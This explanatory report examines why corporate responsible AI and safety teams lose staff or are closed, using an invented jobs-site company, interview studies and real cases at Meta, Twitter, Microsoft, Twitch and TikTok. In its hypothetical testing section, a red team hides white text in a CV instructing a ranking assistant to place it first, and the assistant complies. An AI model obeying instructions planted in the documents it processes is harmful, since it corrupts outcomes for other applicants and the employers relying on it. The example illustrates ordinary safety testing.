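# The employment instability of corporate responsible AI and ethics teams

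## What responsible AI and safety teams do and how they are staffed

Responsible AI teams at technology companies, also called AI ethics teams, look for harms in their company's AI products, such as bias, loss of privacy or misuse, and try to reduce them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work and dates active corporate interest from 2018. In the early studies, individual advocates mostly did this work, and they improvised. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialised jobs for engineers, designers and policy analysts, and committees that oversee them. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), a guide to technology roles for social workers, notes, however, that several companies dissolved or sharply reduced such teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

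Frontier safety teams study and test for severe risks at the developers of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, treats a risk as severe if it involves a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework covers large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of the public; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

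Trust and safety is the oldest of these functions. Its staff develop and enforce the policies that define acceptable behavior and content online, according to the field's membership association, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, traces the term back to at least 1999, with the auction site eBay as an early user. Most trust and safety professionals work outside content moderation, in operations, product, legal, public policy, engineering and research, according to Shulruff and Menking (2026) in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. Outsiders tend to picture the moderators, who review users' posts one by one.

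"Safety staff" covers people in all three functions, which overlap. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies. Their work fell under the headings of responsible AI, AI ethics, and trust and safety, though many trust and safety staff never work on AI ethics. OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, says its "platform safety teams" write the usage rules, monitor how models behave in production, enforce the rules and pass what they learn back to safety teams upstream. Someone who checks how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager could plausibly hold any of the three job titles.

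### One product, from proposal to monitoring

Marlow, an invented company, trains its own large language model and runs a jobs site. A product manager wants to add an assistant that reads applicants' CVs, ranks them for employers and answers applicants' questions in a chat window. Marlow roughly follows the order in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026): identify the risks, measure them, reduce them, review the release, then monitor it.

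Product managers decide which problem a team takes on next and in what order it builds features, so the proposal begins with someone whose job is to get it built. The product manager fills in a short questionnaire. Microsoft has a similar process, in which employees answer a few factual questions and software routes them to the requirements that apply. A tool that ranks job applicants would probably go to closer review there. Microsoft's "Sensitive Uses" program reviews any system whose foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026. At Marlow, safety staff can suggest a different design at this point, when changes are easy to make, but the product manager can decline.

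The risk review comes next. A responsible AI reviewer considers which applicants could lose out, such as parents with career breaks and people with foreign degrees. A trust and safety colleague worries about fake employers who use the chat window to collect passport numbers. The frontier safety team has already tested the underlying model, so it checks only whether the assistant gives the model new tools. They write up the risks with a list of fixes and mark some "before launch", though the vice-president in charge of the jobs site can change that to "later".

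Staff then test the assistant on 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one in each pair shows a two-year career break. The assistant shortlists 300 of the CVs without a break and 210 of those with one. Since nothing else differs, the break has cut an applicant's chance of being shortlisted by 30%. Meanwhile, a red team, which deliberately attacks a system to find its flaws, hides a line of white text in a CV telling the assistant to rank it first, and the assistant does. The engineers add filters, adjust the ranking and repeat the tests.

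Microsoft's account of its image generator MAI-Image-1 shows the same loop in a real product. The team first tested the model without filters and found that it could produce some harmful pictures. It then turned on filters for prompts and images, tested again with its own hostile prompts and a public benchmark, and finally tested child safety separately. The model sometimes drew children when the prompt didn't mention them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". Microsoft made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. Most fixes similarly make the product worse in some way. Safety staff therefore tend to have more freedom to measure a problem than to get it fixed, as Ahlawat and colleagues heard in their interviews.

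At the companies in that study with settled procedures, a release passed several checkpoints, as in privacy and security reviews, and named people approved each stage. Essential changes had to be made before launch, but slower ones could wait for a later version. At Marlow, the career-break gap has shrunk but not closed, and the reviewer recommends waiting a month. The vice-president overrules the reviewer, as the rules allow, launching on schedule to a small group of employers and promising the rest of the fix in the next version.

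After launch, the trust and safety team takes over most of the work. Its staff read user reports, suspend fake employers and escalate serious cases. At Marlow, a moderator can suspend an account in minutes, but only an executive can switch off the assistant. Somebody also has to make sure that what the moderators learn gets back to the people who wrote the tests.

Frontier models go through a parallel process that starts well before there is a product. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring their behavior during internal use, and guarding against misuse after public release. Some test results trigger extra obligations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.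 The rating meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Advice, approval and where the team sits

A safety team's power shows in what happens when its members object to a release and nobody else acts. The team has advisory authority if the release goes ahead, and approval authority if the release has to wait for its signature. Some bodies fall in between and can delay a release until someone has dealt with their concerns.

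At OpenAI, researchers test models and advise on the results, but only executives and directors can stop a launch. The company's published *Preparedness Framework* sets out which risks it tests for and which results call for safeguards. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on the test results and another on the safeguards, judges the remaining risk and tells top management whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Management can approve or reject the advice. A board committee oversees those decisions and can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

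In its scorecard *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, urged OpenAI to stop letting management override the advisory group. It also called on Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to establish clear decision-making authority. The case for the institute's position is that a threshold means little if the people under pressure to launch can waive it. Some safety staff argue the other side. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed was frustrated when product teams cut corners to move faster, but thought product managers should have the last word because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

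In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft makes a company-wide promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Such a promise gives a safety team power only if the company has also settled who decides whether a risk can be sufficiently reduced.

A team's place in the company affects what it hears about and whom it answers to. Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI, which runs the Sensitive Uses reviews. A council of corporate vice-presidents, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, sits above the office and holds quarterly oversight meetings, while "champions" inside the product groups help with daily work. A central office can apply one standard across the company, but it has to find out what everyone is building. Staff inside a product group hear about plans early, but their reporting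 line (the chain of managers who set their budget, priorities and performance reviews) may lead to the person responsible for the launch date. Research laboratories suit people who invent new tests, as one group at Microsoft Research does, but they can be far from launch decisions. A team in the legal or public affairs department can invoke the law, which helps most with harms that the law already covers. A team's location does not determine its authority, since a product group may need the approval of its lone reviewer while a large central office can only give opinions.

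### Terms of employment

Permanent employees have open-ended jobs with the company whose products they review. Contractors work for a fixed term or through another firm, often alongside permanent employees on the same tasks. A vendor is an outside firm that supplies workers or finished work, such as ratings of a model's answers. Platforms outsource much of their content moderation to vendors such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs, often in lower-wage regions, where Blackwell describes a typical moderator reviewing hundreds of items a day for low pay. Companies also buy specialist testing. Microsoft, for example, worked with ten outside firms on general AI risk in the year its report covers.

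The last group is volunteers, employees with another job at the company who give some of their time to AI ethics. Of the 26 people in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, 21 were full-time employees and five were contractors or volunteers. Some of these five filled essential roles that the company had not properly funded. One volunteer had informally taken on part of a senior colleague's work after that colleague was laid off.

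The terms of employment affect who loses a job when the work stops. If Marlow ends its contract with a moderation vendor, hundreds of people may lose their jobs without any layoffs at Marlow. If a manager tells an ethics volunteer to spend her afternoons on her regular job again, her ethics work ends but she stays at the company.

### Five events that headlines run together

News reports use "cut", "disbanded", "ousted" and "gutted" for different things. Legal definitions vary by country, but in ordinary use, a layoff means that the employer ends someone's job for business reasons, such as cost or a change of plan. In a dismissal for cause, the employer ends it over alleged misconduct or poor work, which the person may dispute. A resignation is the employee's own decision, though sometimes one made under pressure. In a transfer, the person stays with the company but moves to another team,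 manager or place. For example, Meta said in January 2025 that it would move trust and safety teams from California to Texas.

All of those happen to people, whereas a closure ends the team itself, whatever happens to its members. For example, the title of OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) does not show whether anyone lost a job.

A reorganization can involve all five. It changes where a team sits in the company, whom it reports to or how its work is divided. Suppose Marlow's responsible AI team has eight permanent employees and two contractors. In March the company announces that responsible AI will be "everyone's job" and that it will disband the central team.

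| What happens | People | Event |
|---|---|---|
| They move to product groups | 4 | Transfer |
| The company abolishes their posts and they leave | 2 | Layoff |
| He turns down a new post writing user manuals and quits | 1 | Resignation |
| The company fires her that week for sending test results to an outside researcher; she says the real reason was her objection to a launch | 1 | Dismissal for cause, disputed |
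| Their contracts run out in June and the company does not renew them | 2 | None of the five |

The team has closed, and four of its ten members still work at Marlow in July. Accurate accounts of what happened could differ. A company spokesman could say in March that the reorganization led to two layoffs, a reporter could write that Marlow had shut down its responsible AI team, and a former member could say that six of the ten were gone by summer.

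Marlow could also have closed the team but kept everyone, by transferring all eight employees and renewing both contracts. Whether anyone kept checking the CV assistant for bias would then have depended on what their new managers asked them to do. Marlow could instead have kept the team together and moved it from the research laboratory to the legal department. No one would have lost a job, but the reviewers would have answered to a different vice-president, who would have set their budget and chosen which products they looked at first.

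## Why these teams are easy to cut

Most safety teams depend on product teams to act on their findings and on executives to keep funding them. This can work for years. But when budgets shrink, a rival launches first, or a supportive executive leaves, the team has to justify its cost, which is hard because its main achievements are harms that didn't happen.

The most direct evidence comes from three interview studies, all now several years old. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed people doing this work in late 2019, when much of it was informal. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, asked why companies that had announced ethics principles so often failed to apply them. Ahlawat and colleagues conducted interviews between February and July 2023, after repeated layoffs in the industry.

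| Study | Interviewees | Recruitment | Authors' employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people (21 in the US) at 19 organizations; 14 worked alone and 11 volunteered their time | Referrals from other interviewees | Partnership on AI, Accenture, Spotify |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff; four worked in machine learning without an ethics role | Contacted over 150 people; many declined, some citing non-disclosure agreements | Stanford, Google |
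| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 people in the US, at eight technology companies | LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and referrals | Princeton, Center for Democracy and Technology |

Nearly everyone in these samples worked on ethics, so they could describe what happened to their own recommendations but mostly had to guess why an executive approved or refused a budget. The interviews also can't be used to estimate the rate of job loss. Ahlawat and colleagues deliberately included people who had left such work within the previous three years, because they knew that turnover was high. Several of their participants lost their jobs before the study began or after the interview.

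### A team without a product

A member of one ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues, "We had no actual responsibility for any product." The team had its own engineers, designers and product managers, but they had to go around the company looking for products to work on. The coworkers who agreed to work with them tended to be those who already cared about fairness and had time to spare.

A product team that helps an ethics team may have to relabel a dataset, pay for a new one out of its own project budget or delay a launch. Ali and colleagues heard that product managers and engineers were usually friendly about the work, but less so when it threatened a deadline. An applied scientist in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues joined a major project three months before launch and got the message "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company already had clear ethics guidelines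 and release procedures.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), based on more recent fieldwork at a single organization, describes a milder form of the same indifference. A governance team offered training, coaching and assessment templates, which project teams largely ignored. One developer said she would use the templates only if the organization required her to. A data scientist, asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

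A director at a large company made the case to Ali and colleagues for leaving product teams to oversee themselves. He argued that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that each product group already had its own standards and launch reviews. He is probably right that a small team could not keep up. But he also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, even though academics had publicly criticized its algorithms for racial bias several times.

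Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to generalize from, but if the pattern is at all common, many of the people who could defend an ethics team at budget time do not know that it exists. Closing an ethics team also does not soon reduce revenue, as closing an advertising team would, and products still launch on schedule or perhaps slightly sooner.

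Ali and colleagues explain this weak position with decoupling, a term from organizational sociology for a gap between the policies an organization announces and what it does. A school principal can announce a new teaching method without checking whether teachers use it, or teachers can use it faithfully while nobody checks whether pupils learn more. Similarly, companies under public pressure can publish AI principles and hire people to apply them while product teams keep working towards the same targets as before. The researchers thought AI ethics was especially prone to a gap between practice and results because the results are hard to measure.

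Ali and colleagues found that the ethics staff they interviewed did change some products, though unevenly, and that critics who call such hiring "ethics washing" oversimplify. They call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs", people who lack the authority to order a change and so rely on persuasion, diplomacy and personal relationships. One of them would find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting any results. Another avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help make a better product. That approach works, but it may also hide what the ethics staff contributed, letting the product team take the credit when the product improves.

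### Success that nobody can see

A product team can usually say how many users or how much revenue a feature brought in, but the ethics staff who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues had no comparable figures. Even after they had changed a product, nobody could tell how much harm the change had prevented, particularly when the technology was new and its uses were hard to foresee. One of them said their arguments compared poorly with a promise to raise the company's main metric by 20% by the end of the third quarter.

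Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble in 2019. Their employers mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue, and staff in product teams tried to measure their work in clicks or customer retention. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards, when it has already hurt people and the company's reputation. This is a good argument, but it persuades only people who believe the problem would have occurred.

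The standard of proof could be very high. A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues about his internship at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. He was asked to look for evidence of real-world harm from the platform that was strong enough to show the company would lose more money by leaving its systems alone than by slowing them down. He could not recall seeing any such evidence.

An example with invented figures shows how little a company can learn from its own experience. Suppose Marlow, the company with the CV assistant, has a safety team that costs $6 million a year. The team lowers the annual chance of a disaster that would cost Marlow $500 million from 4% to 2%.

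| | Without the team | With the team |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the team per year | $0 | $6 million |
| Expected total cost per year | $20 million | $16 million |
| Years in 100 without a disaster, on average | 96 | 98 |
| Average time between disasters | 25 years | 50 years |
| Chance of five years without a disaster | 82% | 90% |

The team is a good investment because it saves an average of $10 million a year over the long run, or $4 million after its own cost. Yet even without the team, Marlow would have no disaster in 96 years out of 100. An executive who closes the team and stays for five years has an 82% chance of leaving with $30 million saved on the team's costs and no disaster. Keeping the team would raise her chance of avoiding a disaster only to 90%, and Marlow would need many decades of records to see the difference. If a disaster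 happens while the team is there, as it still does in two years out of 100, people may well conclude that the team failed.

A useless team would produce much the same record. If the team lowered the risk only from 4% to 3.9%, it would save Marlow $500,000 a year, and closing it would be sensible. In most years, an executive looking at either team sees the expense and no disaster. A cut is therefore poor evidence that the company does not care about harm or that the team was ineffective.

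The team is worth less to the company if other people bear part of the loss. Suppose Marlow pays for half of the damage and its users pay for the rest. The team then saves Marlow $5 million a year but costs it $6 million, so Marlow gains by closing the team even though Marlow and its users together lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the related argument that competition, and for startups the struggle to survive, probably lead frontier AI developers to take less than the efficient level of precaution against rare catastrophes.

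Visible harm strengthens a safety team's position. During scandals and other emergencies, the staff who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues had much more freedom to change products, and they could sometimes turn an urgent fix into a lasting project. Most organizations in the study by Rakova and colleagues acted only under outside pressure, above all disastrous press coverage. Some staff tried to create that pressure before a scandal by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out. A team that prevents scandals for several years may therefore lose its best argument for more money.

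### The executive sponsor

Since the team cannot prove its worth, it needs a senior sponsor who believes in it. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about sponsors who provided money and staff, some of whom also took the ethics team's side when a product leader resisted a change. Without a sponsor, the team's objections may have no effect. A former engineer and ethics worker at a large company told Ali and colleagues that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when it stands in the way of a launch. This person thought executives had no incentive to do so.

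The arrangement lasts as long as the sponsor's interest and budget do. One engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that the work of ethics teams "really can be wiped out overnight".

When budgets shrink, executives look to cut teams that bring in no revenue. Product teams feel the same pressure, and some stop working with ethics staff because they have to get something to market. The ethics team then has less to show for its work just when somebody asks what it is for. Ethics staff who keep their jobs also scale back their plans, because the rest of the company treats their work as optional.

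A race to launch products can weaken a team even at a company with plenty of money. In 2023, some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw product managers and engineers rushing to add generative AI to products without comparable spending on ethics. One product manager tried to track launch dates so there would be time to deal with problems, but product teams sometimes kept the dates secret. Blackwell found a slower version of the problem among trust and safety staff, whom companies expect to support constant growth with limited resources.

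*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the race itself matters. Participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The results suggest that people who fully understand a risk may take it because a rival is ahead, though a game with a single choice between safe and unsafe cannot show what executives do with their staff.

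The evidence is thinnest on what happens when a sponsor leaves, because none of the three groups of researchers followed a team from one executive to the next. Still, the departure clearly puts the team at risk, because a new vice-president takes over its cost but may not share her predecessor's belief in its value. She did not hire its members and may not have been there for the crisis that persuaded the company to create it.

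### What has changed since 2023

The interviews describe the period from 2019 to 2023, and some of the conditions they describe have since changed. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This complaint appears in papers from 2019 through 2025.

That is about three-quarters of the literature, but not 120 independent tests. Most of the researchers relied on interviews, with an average of 27 people, and about 80% of the studies include participants from the United States. A team can also be a low priority without its members losing their jobs. On job security, Deng and colleagues write that design, user-facing and policy roles in responsible AI are "often fragile and lack job security", citing three studies, including those by Rakova and colleagues and Ali and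 colleagues.

The reviewers stopped searching for studies in August 2025. Most of the studies they found concern older kinds of machine learning, and they name generative AI and frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic as gaps. Applying the mechanism to frontier safety teams is therefore an inference from other kinds of companies, though a reasonable one.

The same review also contains contrary evidence. Companies have created specialised jobs since 2023 and have made much of the work routine. Some developers now test for bias out of habit. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some have made good documentation one of their staff's performance targets, which gives those staff something measurable. Deng and colleagues also describe a study in which Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners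 had noticed a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so the good news warrants some caution, although their finding on low priority is unfavorable to the industry.

A bigger problem is that researchers who interview people in responsible AI jobs will mostly miss those who have lost such jobs, unless they seek them out, as Ahlawat and colleagues did.

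A company can make bias tests routine and still understaff its responsible AI team. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners report more dedicated responsible AI roles, but they also report that core AI development has far more staff.

### What makes a team harder to remove

A required release review gives product teams a reason to want to keep the safety team. Suppose a company requires a review before every product launch, and its five reviewers clear ten products a month. If the company lays off four of them, the remaining reviewer clears only two. Eight more launches are then delayed each month, which gives their product managers a reason to complain to the vice-president.

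Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 hoped for compulsory reviews before release but did not have them. At a workshop the researchers held afterwards, several groups went further and proposed a power to stop an AI system, with nobody able to overrule the decision. By 2023, a few of the people Ali and colleagues spoke to worked at companies that required impact assessments at the start of development and a committee's approval for sensitive uses.

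Some participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had built up such reviews themselves. At first the reviews were optional, and ethics staff were "banging on virtual doors" to find product teams that would take part. Later, with support from leadership, the reviews became compulsory. But executives can also make them optional again, or let product managers approve their own work.

Responsible AI work is harder to cut when a law requires it. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Some companies had whole teams for documenting models or reducing bias in ad delivery because of laws that existed or seemed likely. Deng and colleagues report that companies have also funded responsible AI roles before a law takes effect.

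Regulation also changes Marlow's calculation. Suppose a law requires the reviews, and each year that Marlow skips them it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined $20 million. Closing the team then costs Marlow another $10 million a year in expectation. Marlow would also probably pay its first fine within a year or two, and everybody would know that closing the team had led to it.

This protection applies only where the law does. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that where there is no legal risk and fairness would hurt the product, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Another participant's team had moved from transparency and explainability to legal compliance, and this person felt that the team was now doing right by the company but no longer by the people who would use its products.

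A company can also satisfy a rule without keeping the people who make it useful. Deng and colleagues draw a comparison with human resources departments after anti-discrimination laws passed. The scholar Lauren Edelman showed that employers set up procedures that courts treated as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practices stayed the same. Something similar may already be happening with AI. Researchers found that organizations in finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, often formally required bias testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. At the organization studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, one team filled in its assessment templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied.

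## Layoffs and closures of whole teams

Between September 2022 and March 2023, Meta, Twitter (now X), Microsoft and the livestreaming site Twitch each closed a team that looked for harms in the company's products. In 2025 and 2026, Meta and TikTok cut larger groups of safety staff without ending their safety work entirely.

| Team | Task | Size before the cuts | What happened | Company's reason | What remained |
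|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Warn product teams of possible harms to society | 20 to 24 | Meta closed it in September 2022 and moved most members | Teams for specific issues would make better use of the resources | A separate Responsible AI organization |
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | Audit the site's algorithms for bias and other harms | 18 | Twitter laid off all but one in November 2022 | Putting the company "on a healthy path" | One member |
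| Microsoft, ethics and society | Help designers apply the company's AI principles | About 30 in 2020 | Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023 | Product teams should do more of the work | The Office of Responsible AI and staff in product teams |
| Twitch, responsible AI | Check algorithms for unfair recommendations | A handful | Twitch laid off the whole team in March 2023 | The economy | Product teams, now responsible for bias themselves |
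| Meta, risk organization | Review products for privacy and other risks | Unknown | Meta cut more than 100 jobs in October 2025 | Software can make routine decisions | The rest of the organization |
| TikTok, trust and safety | Moderate content and keep users safe | Unknown | TikTok cut jobs in February 2025 and July 2026 | Efficiency, then centralizing work in key hubs | Trust and safety staff in those hubs |

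### Meta and Twitter, 2022

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president at Meta, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Its engineers and ethicists consulted users, academics and outside privacy specialists about new products, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). For example, they advised Facebook Dating against a filter for race, as PC Gamer noted, citing the Wall Street Journal.

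Meta closed the team in September 2022. That July, it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that teams would shrink. According to IT World Canada, the company's spokesperson told reporters that resources for ethical design were better spent on teams for specific issues, and did not mention money troubles. Meta expected most members to find other roles at the company but did not guarantee this. Six months later, Meta said that most were still there and worked directly with product teams, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023).

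The Meta case is therefore a closure with few confirmed job losses. The closed team is easy to confuse with Meta's Responsible AI organization, a separate group that Meta had moved into its Social Impact team that June (Meta, 2022).

Twitter laid off nearly all of its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, which it had formed in 2021 to audit its algorithms. The team had found evidence of racial bias in Twitter's automatic image-cropping tool, and the company stopped using it, according to Gizmodo (2022). The team also ran a "bias bounty", which paid outsiders to find bias in Twitter's systems.

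Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, and layoffs began about a week later. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, was among the first laid off, and only one member of her 18-person team stayed, according to a Washington Post article reposted by Prasashan. Twitter told all staff by email that the layoffs were "unfortunately necessary to ensure the company's success moving forward". It gave no separate reason for cutting the ethics team and did not answer Gizmodo's questions about it.

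The team had expected this and hurried to publish its internal studies before Musk took over, according to a Wired investigation recounted by Business Insider. "We knew the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed," one member said.

### Microsoft, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in two steps. For their March 2023 Platformer article, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton obtained a recording of what a senior manager told staff at the first step.

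Microsoft's ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The company's Office of Responsible AI wrote its principles, but a former member of the ethics and society team said product teams often could not see how the principles applied to them. The ethics and society team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine the harm a product might do and discuss it during development.

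By 2022 the team was studying what could go wrong as Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its products. One of these products was Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text. In a memo, the team warned that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts may be accurate, since Microsoft could have made other changes.

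In October 2022, the month of that launch, Microsoft reduced the team to about seven people in a reorganization. John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, said at a meeting that much of the team would move elsewhere in the company because of "very very high" pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast.

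One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, because the team worried about the harm Microsoft had done to society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he answered. He said that the pressures had not changed and that staff could not see everything he could. He also told them that the team was not going away but "evolving", with product teams doing more of the work and the central group doing less.

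Most members got other jobs at Microsoft. The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, about five months after the reorganization, Microsoft called them to a video meeting with Montgomery for a "business critical update" and told them it was eliminating the team.

Some newspapers date the closure to January, probably because Microsoft began its 10,000 layoffs that month. The recording is good evidence about the October reorganization, which Montgomery explicitly linked to speed, but weaker evidence about the March closure, because by then Microsoft was also cutting thousands of other jobs.

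Microsoft replied that fewer than ten people had lost their jobs and that it still had hundreds working on responsible AI. Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, a repost of a Financial Times article, places those hundreds in the Office of Responsible AI, but Microsoft told the Washington Post and Bove that they worked across the company. The second version is more likely because it comes from Microsoft itself. If it is right, some of these staff may have reported to managers with products to launch.

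Microsoft also told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that over six years it had added people in product teams who worked on its AI principles and had expanded the Office of Responsible AI. It told Duffy, in *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, that it had also set up new responsible AI teams in that time.

Growth over six years is plausible, but the period is a convenient one. Microsoft dates its work on responsible AI to 2017, so almost any staffing level in 2023 would count as growth. Staffing could also have risen over the six years but fallen in the last six months, and none of these statements gives a figure for any earlier year.

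The former employees also thought that nobody would now help designers turn the principles into products, and a larger total does not address that complaint. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft's arrangements were "probably not long-term stable" without the team in the center. However, the Office of Responsible AI was still running formal reviews through its Sensitive Uses program in 2026.

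### Twitch, 2023

Twitch, which Amazon owns, set up a responsible AI team in 2022 to examine its algorithms. At the company's conference for streamers, the team's principal product manager promised fair recommendations and asked streamers to fill in demographic surveys to help the team track discrimination.

The following March, Twitch laid off the whole team, along with about 400 of the company's 2,500 employees. A former member told the Washington Post that Twitch moved other people who had worked on bias to different topics. The Financial Times's source said that teams building AI products became responsible for bias in them. If both accounts are right, Twitch had nobody left working on bias full time.

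Twitch's chief executive attributed the layoffs to the economy, and D'Anastasio (2024) reports that the company was still struggling to stem its losses after two rounds of layoffs in 2023. Twitch had also recently paid for more outside help with user reports, and a former safety employee told Duffy they suspected this made managers feel comfortable cutting their own trust and safety staff.

### Meta and TikTok, 2025 and 2026

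In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that the company had been replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more automated process. He wrote that software could now handle many routine decisions, leaving people to concentrate on the hardest ones. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* adds that the cuts reached the managers of the product risk program and that Meta merged one affected team into its regulatory compliance programs.

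Automation weakens the protection against layoffs that a required review gives a safety team. If five reviewers handle ten products a month and software can clear eight of them, the company can lay off four reviewers without delaying a launch. This is a real saving if the software makes those eight decisions as well as a person would, but product managers have little reason to notice if it doesn't.

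Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, in spring 2026 and moved another 7,000 people, according to *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026). It had also considered cutting some teams by up to 60% under a plan called Project OT. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta then cancelled a second wave of layoffs because its AI agents did less than it had hoped.

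In June 2026, Meta said that AI did half of its content review and that the company planned to raise the share to 90%, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). It is unclear how many in-house jobs this eliminates, partly because platforms outsource so much moderation.

TikTok laid off trust and safety staff in July 2026, for the second year in a row. A spokesperson told The Straits Times that the cuts were meant to centralize parts of the work in "key operating hubs" (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). The company did not attribute the layoffs to automated moderation, although it said it would keep improving safety through new technology.

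TikTok did not say how many people it laid off in Singapore, but an employee who kept her job estimated about 20 in trust and safety, according to AsiaOne's *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring* (2026). The Straits Times, citing Bloomberg, reports about 300 job cuts in Dublin but does not say how many were in trust and safety. The same wave of layoffs also cut more than 450 jobs outside trust and safety, in the technology unit of TikTok's shopping business in Indonesia.

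### Whether companies singled these teams out

A simple way to test whether layoffs hit a team harder than the rest of the company is to compare the share of the team laid off with the share of the whole company laid off in the same round. This test doesn't apply to Meta's Responsible Innovation team, because Meta closed it two months before the company's first mass layoff. The table below adds a few other teams for comparison.

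| Team | Share of the team cut | Share of the company cut |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine learning ethics | 17 of 18 (94%) | About half |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | The last seven or so (100%) | Under 5% |
| Twitch, responsible AI | All | About 16% |
| Twitch, staff monitoring abuse | About 15% | About 16% |
| Twitter, diversity and inclusion | 28 of 30 (93%) | About half |
| Meta, Probability (machine learning research) | All 50 | 13% |

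The Microsoft percentage is based on a workforce of more than 200,000 at the time. Companies often cut whole teams rather than scattered individuals, and any closed team will show a share at or near 100%. The comparison in the first three rows is therefore less damning than it looks.

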